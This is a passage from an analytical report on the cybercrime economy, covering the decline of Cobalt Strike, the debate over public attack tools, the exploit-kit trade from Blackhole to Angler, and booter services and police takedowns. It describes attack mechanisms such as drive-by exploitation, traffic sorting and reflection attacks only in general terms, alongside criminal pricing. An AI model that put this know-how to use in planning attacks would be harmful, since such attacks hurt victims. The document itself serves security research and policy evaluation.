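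| Framework | Jan–Jun 2025 | Jul–Dec 2025 | Jan–Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt Strike | 4,107 | 3,451 | 1,110 |
| Sliver | 1,177 | 1,904 | 3,008 |
| Havoc | 458 | 515 | 357 |
| Together | 5,742 | 5,870 | 4,475 |

Spamhaus's count of 4,107 Cobalt Strike servers in the first half of 2025 may be compatible with the 80% reduction, because the two figures may measure different things. Spamhaus counts all the servers it finds over six months, while Fortra may have counted the copies that were active at one time. Spamhaus was finding about 23 servers a day, and Fortra reported that a server now stayed up for less than two weeks after detection. Together, those figures imply that at most about 320 were running at once. That would be roughly a third of the number Microsoft saw in 2023, or less if most servers went down sooner. The campaign may therefore have greatly shortened the life of each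 server while doing much less to stop criminals from setting up new ones.

Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) also points to a more modest decline. Cobalt Strike's share of the servers running offensive security tools fell from about two thirds in 2024 to just over half in 2025, but the company attributes this partly to the larger number of other tools it had begun to track. The number of Cobalt Strike servers it detected fell only slightly. Recorded Future's counts include servers that testers run legitimately, so they are a poor measure of illegal copies.

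The 68% drop in early 2026 is much larger, but Spamhaus is unsure whether disruption caused it or criminals changed tools. The table suggests some of both. Sliver gained 1,104 servers while Cobalt Strike lost 2,341, so even if every new Sliver server replaced a Cobalt Strike one, that would account for less than half of the loss. But control servers of all kinds fell by 30% in the same period, which suggests that part of the decline was not specific to Cobalt Strike. A temporary surge may also have inflated the 2025 figure. Censys' *Recap of a Suspicious Surge in Cobalt Strike* describes a sharp, short-lived rise in December 2025 on a few newly allocated networks.

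Years before Sliver's growth, Recorded Future had forecast that attackers would adopt more of the free frameworks, including Sliver, according to Sharma in *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack*. Sliver's code is public, so it has no vetted customers and no cracked copies. The legal strategy that worked, at least in part, against Cobalt Strike would therefore be difficult to repeat against Sliver.

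### The dispute over publishing attack tools

Security researchers have argued for years about whether anyone should release such tools to the public. Critics say that a free tool arms attackers and spares them from developing their own. Supporters say that testers need up-to-date tools, that defenders learn from them, and that newcomers to the profession need something to practise with. HITB's conference talk abstract *Offensive Security Tooling is Great, Here is a Defender Telling You Why* argues that teams who detect attacks improve by studying published tools.

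Both sides were relying mostly on experience and conviction. Paul Litvak, then at the security company Intezer, noted how little evidence there was and tried to supply some (Litvak, 2020, in *VB2020*). He compiled public attack tools in many configurations to find the patterns their code leaves in a finished program, then searched for those patterns in millions of malware samples, some of which researchers had already attributed to particular groups. The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020) gives a total of 80 projects, plus 29 script-based tools that Litvak added from published reports. ZDNet's *Malware gangs love open source offensive hacking tools* (2020) gives a total of 129.

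Litvak found that attackers at every level of skill used public tools. The least capable groups copied and pasted code they barely understood, and often forgot to remove text that gave them away. More capable criminals adapted the tools and built them into their own. The most sophisticated users, often working for governments, sometimes chose a public tool because everybody else had it. Turla, one such group, had been using Metasploit for its initial infections for two years. If an infection failed, the victim found only traces of Metasploit, which could have come from anyone.

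So public tools saved time and money for experts as well as beginners. Litvak thought criminal groups had a particular reason to use them, because these groups have less money than governments and have to spend it carefully. Experts can use the time they save to attack more victims.

The map is limited evidence about novices. It covers only groups that security companies had noticed and named, so it would miss a teenager who ran an unmodified copy of Metasploit against one school. It records which groups used a tool, but not how many attacks they carried out or how much damage they did. It also can't show what they would have done without the tool, although one finding is suggestive. Public tools for stealing passwords were unpopular, and Litvak's explanation was that underground forums already offered better ones. If that is right, withdrawing a public tool would deprive attackers only of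 its advantage over the best criminal substitute. That advantage would be close to nothing for password stealers, but may be considerable for a full framework. Litvak doubted that publishing remote-control frameworks was beneficial, because they contain everything an attacker needs for the next intrusion.

Defenders did benefit from the attackers' borrowing, because they can search for code that many groups share. By searching for one popular public library, Intezer found samples of Lazarus group tools that almost no antivirus product had detected, although this benefit partly repairs a harm that publication helped to cause. Litvak had no comparable data on how much testers and defenders gain from the tools in their ordinary work.

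ZDNet also reports that attackers rarely used tools that required a deeper understanding, even obviously powerful ones. Litvak therefore suggested that researchers deliberately make their tools more complex or leave odd values in the code that defenders can recognise. Mimikatz, a well-known tool for moving through a network, has such a value. The access tickets it forges last ten years by default, and almost no real ticket lasts that long. An odd value barely hinders an honest tester, but an attacker who knows about it can change it. Complexity is harder to remove, but it also makes the tools harder for testers to use.

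## Exploit kits, 2006 to 2016

An exploit kit sits on a web server and attacks the computers of people who visit, so its user doesn't have to find vulnerable machines as a Metasploit user does. When somebody opens a page that leads to the kit, it checks which browser, operating system and plug-ins (add-on programs, such as Java and Flash, that browsers used for things like games and video) they have and sends an exploit that should work against that setup. If the exploit succeeds, the kit installs whatever malware its user has chosen. Researchers call this a drive-by download because the victim only has to open a page. Many of the vulnerabilities that kits attacked were in plug-ins.

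### From a $20 program to a rental service

*Evolution of Exploit Kits*, by Chen and Li of the security company Trend Micro, dates the first recorded kit, WebAttacker, to 2006. It sold on the Russian underground market for $20, including technical support. That December, three Russian programmers released the first full version of MPack for $1,000. Its control panel showed users more about their victims, such as their locations. More than 3,000 hacked websites eventually sent visitors to MPack. The paper lists 70 kits that appeared from 2006 to 2014, 20 of them in 2012.

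Buyers of the early kits usually paid once and installed the software on a server themselves. Phoenix, for example, cost $400 for use on one domain in November 2009 and at least $2,200 a few years later. Blackhole, which appeared in 2010, could also be rented. Its author supplied a server with the kit already installed, registered the domain names and kept the exploits up to date, so the customer only had to choose the malware and find visitors.

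Sources differ on Blackhole's price. *Manufacturing Compromise*, by Grier, Ballard and colleagues, gives a range from $50 for an hour to $500 for a month, and they say they can't explain why the range is so narrow. Perhaps the $50 was for a day, as it later was with two other kits, RIG and Fallout. Group-IB, a Russian security company that helped investigate Blackhole, gives $500 for a month on its author's server or $700 for three months on the customer's own. *EKHUNTER*, by Eshete, Alhuzali and colleagues, puts an annual licence at about $1,500.

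Eshete and colleagues call the kits "push-button" and note that they came with manuals, installation scripts and customer support, so customers didn't need to be programmers. The researchers also examined the code of 30 kits and found more than 180 vulnerabilities in 16 of them, which suggests that the kits' developers were not always careful programmers.

Blackhole's author was Dmitry Fedotov, a Russian in his twenties who called himself Paunch. According to Group-IB, he had more than 1,000 customers and earned $50,000 a month. He could have earned that much by renting to 100 customers at $500 a month, or to about 214 at $700 a quarter, so the 1,000 probably includes everyone who had ever paid, most of whom were not renting at any one time. The number renting at once would be higher if the $50,000 was profit after expenses.

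New exploits cost far more than renting a kit. Krebs on Security (2013), journalist Brian Krebs's site, reports that Fedotov worked with a broker calling himself J.P. Morgan, who announced a budget of $100,000 for zero-days and soon doubled it. The exploits they bought went into Cool, a more exclusive kit that rented for $10,000 a month. Customers who paid $500 for Blackhole presumably got older exploits than Cool's customers did.

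### The division of labour

The kit's maintainer does only part of the work. Somebody also has to supply visitors, known in the trade as traffic, by hacking popular websites, sending spam or buying advertisements. Somebody has to provide the malware and make money from the infected machines, for instance by stealing bank passwords, selling fake antivirus software or demanding a ransom. One person could do all of this, but by 2012 an attacker could buy most of it.

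Prosecutors later described the same specialisation. The US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Maksim Silnikau*, an indictment of three alleged distributors of the Angler kit, accuses them of selling "traffic" (access to people browsing the web), "loads" (machines already infected) and "logs" (stolen passwords and banking details) to other criminals. For $2,500, one defendant allegedly agreed to build another defendant a system for sorting visitors. Such systems send the attack only to people whose machines look vulnerable and show everyone else a harmless advertisement, which makes the attack harder for security companies to notice.

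Some services sold exploits and web traffic together. Grier and colleagues describe one called SellMeYourTraffic, which paid website owners $0.80 to $3.00 per thousand visits, regardless of quality, and quietly sent the visitors to Blackhole. A Russian service, Traffbiz, paid $1.60 per thousand visits from Russia. Customers of these services supplied their malware and paid to have it installed. They didn't have to run an exploit kit, but they still had to make money from the infected machines.

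### What Grier and colleagues measured

Grier and colleagues, from several universities and Google, studied the trade in the spring of 2012. They started with 77,353 web addresses that Google's Safe Browsing system had detected attacking browsers, and 4,967 distinct programs that those attacks had installed. They collected another 5,341 programs by repeatedly visiting pages that volunteers had reported as belonging to Blackhole or Phoenix. They then ran malware samples on isolated Windows machines and used software to group them by behaviour, such as the servers they contacted, the changes they made to the machine and what appeared on the screen. Analysts identified the groups by hand.

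The drive-by downloads contained 32 families of malware, while the malicious email attachments collected for comparison contained only six. Most of these were worms about nine years old whose control servers were long gone. This suggests that in 2012, criminals with current malware preferred to deliver it through the browser rather than by email attachment.

Every copy of a kit builds its web addresses in much the same pattern, so the researchers could tell which kit was behind many of the attacks. Blackhole accounted for 29% of the domains that delivered the attacks, and Incognito, the runner-up, for 13%. (The study describes the 29% as a share of malicious URLs, but its table counts domains.) Another 45% of the domains served a malware file directly, so the researchers couldn't tell which kit, if any, was behind them. Among the domains with a recognisable kit, Blackhole's share was about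 55%.

Blackhole delivered nine of the 17 malware families that drew the most visits, including bank-password stealers and fake antivirus programs. By contrast, 92% of Incognito's domains delivered a single password stealer, SpyEye. So Blackhole probably had many customers with different businesses, nearly all of them after money, unlike the teenagers who released worms a decade earlier. One of the 17 families carried out denial-of-service attacks, but it drew only 1.6% of the visits.

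About half of the visits went to domains that installed droppers, programs that let their owner sell the infected machine to other criminals. A dropper's owner still needs buyers, but doesn't have to steal from a bank account or collect a ransom. This suggests that many people who infected machines left the theft or extortion to others.

The study can't show how many customers there were or how skilled they were. Anyone could buy the password stealer Zeus, so one malware family may represent hundreds of people, and one person may use several families. A professional who rents Blackhole to save time leaves the same traces as a beginner who has no alternative. Krebs reports, without saying how he knows, that most of Blackhole's customers used it to spread Zeus and Citadel, another program for stealing from bank accounts. People who could empty business accounts and move the money were not novices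 at crime, even if they couldn't write an exploit.

The visit counts also have limits, because the researchers estimated them from records of computers looking up domain names, and about three quarters of those records came from one American internet provider. A visit did not always lead to an infection. The well-known infection rate for Blackhole, 9% to 14% of visitors, comes from screenshots of the kit's control panel, not from the study's own measurements. Sellers and proud customers are the people most likely to publish such screenshots, so the typical rate may have been lower.

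The best evidence about the economics is how long the domains lasted. Domains that delivered attacks were in use for a median of 2.5 hours, while the pages that sent visitors to them, mostly hacked but otherwise legitimate websites, had been in use for a median of 44 days. When Google flagged an attack domain directly, it took a median of 17 hours, long after most attack domains had disappeared. The kit's operator could switch to a new domain while the hacked websites kept sending visitors. The median hacked website had 30 lookups a day in the data, while the top 1% had more than 22,500, about a quarter as many as google.com. A popular hacked website was therefore worth much more than an attack domain and was harder to replace.

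### The break-even point

In an invented example of how the costs broke down, two customers each rent Blackhole for a month at $500 and pay another $50 for Fedotov's encryption service, which hid malware from antivirus programs. They buy visits at $3 per thousand, and one visitor in ten becomes infected.

| | Small customer | Large customer |
|---|---|---|
| Visits bought | 100,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Cost of visits | $300 | $6,000 |
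| Rent and encryption | $550 | $550 |
| Total cost | $850 | $6,550 |
| Machines infected | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| Income needed per machine | 8.5 cents | 3.3 cents |

The kit's rent is 59% of the small customer's costs but only 8% of the large customer's. Larger businesses spent nearly all their money on visitors, so even if Blackhole had been free, the large customer would still have needed 3.0 cents per machine. Real customers probably paid more than $3 per thousand visitors, because a service paid website owners that much before adding its own margin.

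If the small customer installs ransomware that demands $300, three payments from 10,000 machines cover the costs. If 2.9% of the victims pay, the rate Cisco later used for Angler, the customer makes about $87,000 in a month after spending $850. Fedotov reportedly earned $50,000 a month from all his customers together. He would hardly have rented out his kit for $500 if anyone could make $87,000 with it, so part of the job must have been much harder than these prices suggest.

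Traffic is a more likely obstacle than the exploits, which all of Blackhole's customers had access to. A traffic service that accepts pop-ups and blind clicks will probably deliver many visits from bots, already infected machines and people with little to steal. Getting good traffic required hacking popular websites or getting past advertising companies' checks. The other possible obstacle is getting paid, because thousands of small ransoms are hard to collect without leading the police to the collector.

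Zain Qaiser, a British computer science student, made a living from these two jobs. According to the National Crime Agency's *A top level cyber criminal who targeted hundreds of millions of computers*, he used fake documents and bogus companies to pose as a legitimate advertising agency and bought advertising space on pornographic websites. The advertisements sent visitors to Angler, which his Russian-speaking partners ran. Angler installed malware that locked the browser, displayed a fake police notice and demanded $300 to $1,000. An accomplice in the United States moved ransom money onto prepaid cards, withdrew it as cash and converted it into cryptocurrency for him.

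Qaiser received more than £700,000 and was later sentenced to six years and five months in prison. He seems to have started in his teens, but he was not a novice in the way that Parson or de Wit was. Because he used a ready-made kit, he did not have to write exploits, but he had other skills that the kit's makers needed. The agency says he was useful to the group because he spoke English, knew the advertising business and could deceive people. When advertising companies tried to stop him, he blackmailed them and hit at least two with denial-of-service attacks, which cost them at least £500,000.

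### How much one operation could earn

The best-known estimate of a kit user's income comes from Talos, Cisco's security research group. Talos worked with a hosting company that Angler's users favoured and found a server that monitored 147 others. Those 147 stood between victims and the kit, and each lasted about a day. Security Affairs gives the calculation for one of them:

- It sends exploits to 9,000 machines and infects 40% of them, or 3,600.
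- Of these, 62% (2,232) receive ransomware.
- If 2.9% of their owners pay $300 each, the server brings in about $19,400.

Across 147 servers, that comes to about $2.9 million a month, or $34 million a year. According to SecurityWeek, the same method gives about 529,000 infected machines in the month. Nick Biasini of Cisco Talos attributed about half of the Angler activity Talos observed to this one operation, and Talos doubled the operation's estimated income to suggest that Angler as a whole could bring in more than $60 million a year.

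The server counts are fairly reliable, but the income is a guess. The payment rate came from a Symantec study of ransomware victims, not from data on Angler's victims. If 1% had paid, the yearly total would have been about $12 million. The month, July 2015, was also unusual because Angler had exploits for several Flash vulnerabilities that Adobe had not yet patched. The National Crime Agency later put Angler's turnover at about $34 million a year, according to Police Professional's *Suspected head of prolific cybercrime groups arrested and extradited*. That is so close to Talos's total that the agency was probably repeating it, so it doesn't count as confirmation.

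Angler's 40% infection rate may not be comparable to Blackhole's 9% to 14%. Talos also counted 90,000 targeted visitors, of whom only 9,000 received an exploit. If all these figures describe the same server, Angler infected 4% of everyone who arrived.

The concentration of activity matters more than the exact sum for judging the role of novices. If one operation accounts for half the activity, the number of customers is a poor guide to who does the damage. Beginners may have rented Angler too, but they and all the other professionals together would account for only the other half.

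### After Blackhole

Russian police arrested Fedotov in early October 2013. Within hours of the news of his arrest, Malwarebytes' *Blackhole exploit kit author reportedly arrested, changes already noticeable* (2013) reported that a service used to encrypt the kit had gone offline. In April 2016 a Moscow court sentenced him to seven years in a penal colony (Krebs on Security, 2016).

Chen and Li counted 28 active kits in 2013 and 16 in 2014, while the number of new ones fell from 14 to three. They suggest the arrest may have frightened other developers. That is plausible, but fewer kits can carry out just as many attacks, and Blackhole's customers had plenty of alternatives. The SweetOrange kit accounted for more than a third of the attacks Trend Micro saw in 2014. The gang behind the Reveton browser locker appears to have moved from Cool to Angler, according to SonicWall's *Angler Exploit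 Kit drive by attack (June 25, 2014)* (2014).

Fedotov's broker, who used the alias J.P. Morgan, also stayed in business. Soon after the arrest, he raised his budget for exploits to $450,000 and announced plans for a new kit whose exploits "will be used only by us". The US Department of Justice has since linked that alias to Maksim Silnikau, whom it has indicted and accuses of distributing Angler from October 2013. If the allegation is right, the arrest stopped Fedotov from renting a cheap kit to a thousand people, but his better-funded partner remained free to work on Angler, which was more dangerous.

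It is still unclear who owned Angler. Kaspersky's *Angler by Lurk* says the Lurk gang, which robbed Russian banks, developed it and rented it out, while the National Crime Agency says Qaiser's group owned and operated it. The two groups may have overlapped, or one may have been the other's biggest customer.

Angler was technically better than Blackhole. In early 2015 it quickly added a series of Flash zero-days, and it could run malware in memory without saving a file that an antivirus program might scan. Sophos found that more than half of the malware Angler delivered in April 2015 was ransomware. By May, Angler made up over 80% of Sophos's exploit kit detections, according to Naked Security's *Is the Angler exploit kit dead?* (2016). The National Crime Agency puts Angler's peak at 40% of all exploit kit infections. The figures may differ because one covers a single company's detections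 in one month and the other is a broader estimate of infections, but Angler was the market leader either way.

### The collapse of 2016

Angler then disappeared within weeks, and most of the remaining trade shrank with it.

| 2016 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Angler vanishes for a few weeks, then returns |
| Late April to May | The Nuclear kit stops |
| Mid-May | Angler's traffic begins to fall sharply |
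| Early June | Russia announces about 50 arrests in the Lurk case; Necurs, a huge network of infected machines that sends spam, goes silent |
| 7 June | Sophos detects Angler for the last time |
| Late June | Necurs returns |
| September | The Neutrino kit shuts down |

*Exploit kit traffic drops by 96% since April, what is happening?* (Paganini, 2016) reports the largest fall but doesn't say who measured it. The director of threat intelligence at the security company Proofpoint put the fall from January to September at 93%, according to an article on the company's website. The two figures cover different periods, so they don't exactly confirm each other, but traffic probably fell by more than 90% during 2016.

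The timing suggests that the arrests caused Angler's disappearance. Talos found further evidence in domain registrations. About 85% of the more than 125 domains used to control Lurk's malware belonged to one account. Biasini reports that the same account owned a domain that delivered malware for Angler and domains connected to Necurs. When Angler vanished in January, the people who supplied its visitors waited for it to return. In June most of the large suppliers switched to RIG or Neutrino, so they evidently didn't expect it back.

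But the arrests can't explain everything. Nuclear stopped a month earlier, shortly after researchers published detailed studies of how it worked. Paganini also quotes Proofpoint as saying that Angler's traffic was already falling sharply in mid-May. The operators may have known the police were coming, or customers may have been leaving for other reasons. Naked Security suspected a link with the arrests but warned that the timing doesn't prove it.

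### Arrests or better browsers

The main rival explanation is that the kits were running out of exploits. In 2013 their most common target was Java. Then Oracle made Java block unsigned browser programs by default, and by 2014 kit authors had stopped adding new Java exploits. They turned to Internet Explorer, but Microsoft then released a major update that made a common type of flaw much harder to exploit. Chen and Li found only one more Internet Explorer exploit in the kits after that, and Microsoft quickly patched the flaw it used. That left Flash, and in 2016 the security company Qualys found that its customers were patching Flash about 40% faster than the year before. Newer versions of Windows also had extra protection against the kinds of exploit that kits used, and browsers increasingly updated themselves without asking the user.

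In the example above, a fall in the infection rate from 10% to 1% would raise the small customer's break-even point from 8.5 cents per machine to 85 cents. Ransomware could still be profitable at that cost, but malware that earns a few cents from fake ad clicks could not. Exploits had been a small part of a customer's costs because somebody else kept finding or buying them, and cheap traffic could not make up for the shortage once new ones became scarce.

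The price of spreading malware with Neutrino reportedly rose by about 20% when Angler vanished. This suggests that customers still wanted kits but fewer were available, as one would expect after arrests. If better browsers had been the main cause of the collapse in June, kits would have become less useful and their rents should have fallen.

Later events suggest otherwise. After Fedotov's arrest, a stronger kit dominated the market within about 18 months. Biasini reasonably expected the same to happen again, but no kit ever replaced Angler on that scale. Police had arrested the leading developers both times, so something else must have changed, and the most obvious candidate is the declining supply of usable exploits. The arrests probably explain why the trade collapsed when it did, but it probably didn't recover because browsers and plug-ins had improved.

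Other factors make the cause hard to isolate, though. Neutrino shut down in September after Cisco and the domain registrar GoDaddy disrupted the malicious advertising that brought it traffic, so action against traffic also played a part. Criminals had also found another way to deliver malware, one that didn't need exploits.

### Where the customers went

The alternative was to email people Office documents containing macros, which are small programs inside a document, and persuade them to switch the macros on. The Locky ransomware and the Dridex banking malware, which had both relied mainly on exploit kits, moved largely to spam. When Necurs came back after three weeks of silence, it was sending both. Patrick Wheeler of Proofpoint said criminals were finding it "much easier to use social engineering", meaning tricking people, than to exploit a vulnerability. Karl Sigler of the security company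 Trustwave disagreed that tricking people was cheaper or easier, because mass deception requires a network to send the spam and targeted deception requires research.

Both could be right about different people. A gang that already controlled a botnet like Necurs could switch from exploits to emailing convincing fake invoices at little extra cost. A beginner who had been renting a kit and buying cheap clicks had no botnet and would have had to rent one too. So the move to email may have been harder for novices than for professionals, although there are no figures on how many of either group made it.

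The 93% or 96% fall therefore overstates the benefit to victims, perhaps by a lot, because it covers only one method of infection. Biasini saw Locky almost vanish in June, along with much of Dridex, which is good evidence that people were briefly safer. But nobody seems to have measured how much of the total harm returned through other methods.

Silnikau's alleged career shows the same shift. When the exploits were gone, the people who could supply visitors and collect money found new uses for those skills. According to the indictment, his group kept using malicious advertisements until 2022, well after Angler's end, for browser lockers, fake virus warnings and other scams. The Justice Department also accuses him of creating a ransomware operation called Ransom Cartel in 2021.

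A smaller trade in kits survived. Recorded Future's *Exploit Kits, Though in Decline, Remain Powerful Tool for Delivering Malware* (2020) counted ten new kits in 2017, five in 2018 and four in 2019. Fallout, one of the leading kits, cost $1,300 a month by 2020, more than twice what Blackhole had rented for. RIG's seller asked $1,200 a month in December 2019 and claimed an infection rate of 10% to 15%, but suspended the business in September 2020. In 2020 Fallout was still exploiting Internet Explorer and Flash flaws that had been patched long before, so it mostly infected outdated machines.

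The remaining sellers had become selective, typically accepting 25 to 30 clients and checking their technical skills and reputation, mainly for security reasons. Recorded Future still describes kits as an easy way into crime for less capable people, which seems inconsistent with that vetting. A complete beginner would have struggled to rent one of the better kits in 2020, though it had apparently been easy in 2012. Meanwhile, many ransomware gangs, and the affiliates who spread ransomware for a share of the proceeds, had begun buying access to company networks from criminals who had already broken in.

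Adobe stopped supporting Flash at the end of 2020, and Microsoft retired Internet Explorer in 2022, so the surviving kits lost their two main targets. It is hard to say how many kits are left in 2026 because private ones leave few public traces. But a kit that works against an up-to-date browser needs a steady supply of new exploits, which are probably far too valuable to rent to strangers for $500 a month.

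## Denial-of-service attacks for hire

An exploit kit's customers still had to attract visitors and make money from the infected machines. Customers of booters, the websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, usually just want the target offline, so they don't need to do either. Of all the packaged tools since the 1990s, booters are the most likely to have brought in people who would not otherwise have attacked anyone.

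### What the customer buys

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) puts the typical price at $10 to $20 for a month of attacks strong enough to disrupt a home connection or a website without specialist protection. Each attack typically lasts five to ten minutes, according to *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025), though customers can order several in a row. Major sites can usually withstand these attacks.

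The operator does the technical work. In the most common method, called reflection, the operator's servers send small requests to badly configured computers around the Internet and forge the victim's address as the sender. Those computers then send much larger replies to the victim and fill up its connection. The customer doesn't need to know that those computers exist. TechRadar's *DDoS-for-hire operation taken down in major police sting* describes services whose users needed only the victim's network address and €10.

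Some booter operators are not very skilled either. Many started as customers, and some small booters only resell attacks from larger ones. In 2025, Polish police arrested four people aged 19 to 22 who were suspected of running six booters (The Hacker News, 2025).

### Customers and victims

Collier and colleagues had the order logs of three booters.

| Booter | Period covered | Attacks logged | Attacks per day |
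|---|---|---|---|
| booter.io | March to September 2014 | 285,414 | 1,700 |
| vDOS | May to July 2016 | 169,845 | 2,000 |
| Webstresser | October 2017 to February 2018 | 412,059 | 3,100 |

The usual figure for vDOS, "more than 150,000 attacks", comes from Brian Krebs's report on its leaked database. But the log covers only 12 weeks, so the service must have launched far more attacks over its lifetime. Krebs also reported that the operators earned more than $600,000 in two years. If vDOS had kept up its 2016 rate throughout those two years, it would have launched about 1.5 million attacks, at roughly 40 cents each. It was probably less busy at first, so the price per attack may have been somewhat higher.

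Titaniumstresser reportedly launched 1.7 million attacks. Its operator, a British teenager, carried out 594 of them himself, against 181 targets. That is about 0.03% of the total, so customers presumably launched nearly all the rest. He received a 24-month sentence, which a court later cut to 21 months.

The number of customers is less certain. According to Verdict, Webstresser had 151,000 registered users and was used for more than 4 million attacks. That is about 26 attacks per account, though the average among people who launched attacks was probably higher, since some accounts go unused.

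The logs don't record how skilled a customer was, but court records suggest that some were very young. One 17-year-old pleaded guilty to an attack after police investigated users of the LizardStresser booter. He received a 12-month sentence and was ordered to pay his victim more than £1,000. The best evidence of inexperience comes from Vu and colleagues, who hosted the warning page shown to visitors to a seized booter. Only 2.3% of visits came through a public proxy, a server that hides the visitor's address, and none came through the anonymity network Tor. By comparison, more than 60% of transactions at a service for disguising cryptocurrency payments came through anonymous connections. Some visitors to the warning page may only have been curious, and cautious customers may have stayed away, but experienced criminals usually hide their addresses.

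Europol, the EU's police agency, said in April 2026 that skilled and well-funded groups may also rely on booters to customise their attacks, according to The Hacker News (2026).

Most victims seem to be people at home, often gamers whose opponents want them disconnected. Collier and colleagues cite an analysis of reflection attacks in which home users made up 98% of victims in the UK, 89% in the United States and Germany, and 71% in France. More than half of the attacks lasted under five minutes. Collier and colleagues also cite studies with lower figures. Noroozian and colleagues found 62% of victims, but only about 48% of attacks, on the networks that connect subscribers to the Internet. Jonker and colleagues, who also counted other kinds of denial-of-service attack, found that most hit web servers. So home connections are probably the main target of booters, but not of denial-of-service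 attacks in general.

Some booter attacks do more damage than most. Teenagers have used booters to disrupt online exams at their schools, and the six booters closed in 2025 had been used to attack schools, government services and businesses. After Dutch police led the seizure of Webstresser in April 2018, attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled for about four weeks, presumably in revenge.

### What happened when police intervened

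Collier and colleagues used five years of records from honeypots that imitate the badly configured computers used in reflection. When a booter sends a honeypot a forged request, the honeypot records the victim's address. At least 70% of the attacks in each of the three logs above probably used reflection, so honeypots are a good way to measure booter attacks. But they miss some attacks. They recorded 97% of Webstresser's attacks of three common types, but only a third of its attacks overall.

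The researchers then fitted a regression to the weekly totals from June 2016 to April 2019, when attacks were growing steadily. In outline, it is:

log(expected attacks in a week) = constant + 0.010 × week number + month + Easter + police actions

Because the equation uses logarithms, the 0.010 means growth of about 1% a week, or about two thirds a year. Each police action has a term that applies only while its effect lasts. The term for the FBI's action in December 2018 is −0.393, which means attacks were at about 67.5% of the expected level.

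The model contains five such drops. The last column below multiplies the size of each drop by its length to give the number of weeks' worth of normal attacks that did not happen.

| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration | Weeks' worth of attacks avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter market, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Sentencing over vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
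| Seizure of Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| Sentencing over the Mirai botnet and other events, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
| FBI seizes 15 domains and charges three operators, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |

Together these come to nearly 12 weeks' worth of attacks over about 150 weeks, or 8%. That reduction is worthwhile, but growth of 1% a week would cancel an 8% cut in about two months.

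HackForums was a large English-language hacking forum where booters advertised and customers compared them. Its owner closed the booter section after a phone call with an FBI agent. No booter lost its servers, but customers found it harder to choose one and newcomers found it harder to discover them. The effect can't be attributed entirely to the closure, because police in several countries arrested 34 people in an operation against booter users that December, in the middle of the 13 weeks.

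The way the researchers chose the five events is also a problem. They looked for periods when attacks fell well below the trend, added a term for each to their model, and then matched it to the news. Their timeline contains 12 dated events in those 150 weeks, so even a random dip would often have had one nearby. The statistical significance of the drops is therefore weak evidence that the events caused them.

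Other evidence suggests that the FBI's action probably did cause the fall in attacks. It took seven booters offline at once, including two of the three biggest. Attacks also fell according to the running totals that booters display on their own websites, and growth resumed in March, when one of the closed booters returned under a similar name. Attacks on France barely changed, perhaps because French customers have their own booters. The cause of the 40% drop in October is less certain. Collier and colleagues found no consistent effect from court cases and suspect that other events had disrupted the market at the time.

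### The British adverts

From late December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency bought Google adverts that appeared when people in the UK searched for booters. The adverts warned young people that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. According to Vu and colleagues, the campaign cost only a few thousand pounds.

Collier and colleagues compared attacks on the UK and the United States, indexing both to 100 in June 2016. During 2017, the trend line had a slope of 5.3 for the United States and 3.2 for the UK. While the adverts ran, the American slope rose to 6.8 and the British slope fell to −0.1, almost flat. Attacks on the UK began to grow again after August.

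This comparison assumes that attackers mostly choose victims in their own country, which is plausible for gamers, and it covers only one country over half a year. A British court had sentenced a 19-year-old over vDOS just before the adverts began, and police arrested one of Webstresser's alleged administrators in the UK while the adverts were running. Later campaigns in other European countries had mixed short-term effects, according to Vu and colleagues, so the British result may have been unusually good.

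If the adverts did work, they must have worked mainly on people looking for their first booter, because a regular customer doesn't need to search for one. Attacks on the UK stopped growing but did not fall, which is what one would expect if the adverts put off newcomers but not existing customers. Collier and colleagues conclude that the growth, at least in the UK, came from new users. This is the most direct evidence that booters were increasing the number of attackers, rather than leading the same people to order more attacks.

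### The seizures of 2022 and 2023

On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those in operation. The seizures were part of Operation PowerOFF, a long-running series of international police actions against booters. A second wave in May 2023 took 13 more domains from 11 booters, nine of which had already lost domains in the first wave. Some of Vu's team had helped the police test and rank the booters beforehand.

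Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 25 came back, after a median of 19 hours. Most changed only the ending of their web address. But the new sites had 80% to 90% fewer visits than the old ones.

Vu and colleagues report that attacks worldwide fell by 20% to 40% and recovered within about six weeks. They used four data sources, including alerts from customers of the security company Netscout. The percentages below are converted from their regression terms, so they adjust for trends and seasons.

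| Source | Attacks per week before and after | Change after the seizures | Change at Christmas 2021, without seizures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch honeypots | 45,000 to 25,000 | −39% | −37% |
| AmpPot honeypots | 80,000 to 40,000 | −43% | +24% (not significant) |
| Netscout alerts, mainly for the types booters use | 100,000 to 70,000 | −16% | −18% |
| Booters' own counters | 55 million to 45 million | −13% | −9% (not significant) |

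The totals are not comparable, because the booters claimed about a thousand times as many attacks as either set of honeypots recorded and must have been counting something different or exaggerating. Still, the counts from all four sources fell at the same time, and an exaggerated count can show a real decline if the exaggeration stays constant.

Christmas is a bigger problem, because in two of the four sources attacks fell about as much the Christmas before, when there were no seizures. The data cover only two Christmases, too few to establish how attacks normally change over the holiday. Vu and colleagues accept that their estimate may be an upper bound that combines the effects of the seizures and the season. The AmpPot data are the best evidence that the seizures had an effect of their own, because they show a large fall in 2022 and none in 2021.

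The second wave had no statistically significant effect in any of the sources. All 11 booters returned, after a median of 42 hours. AmpPot shows a fall of about a third, but the margin of error runs from a 58% fall to a 9% rise, and the other three sources show little change or an increase.

Attacks recovered even though the returning booters had lost most of their visitors, partly because the two largest booters survived both waves. Those two accounted for more than half of the attacks recorded by the booters' own counters. New small booters also appeared. And many of the lost visitors may have launched few attacks. If a few heavy users order most attacks, a booter can lose 80% of its visitors but a much smaller share of its orders.

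### Operation PowerOFF in 2026

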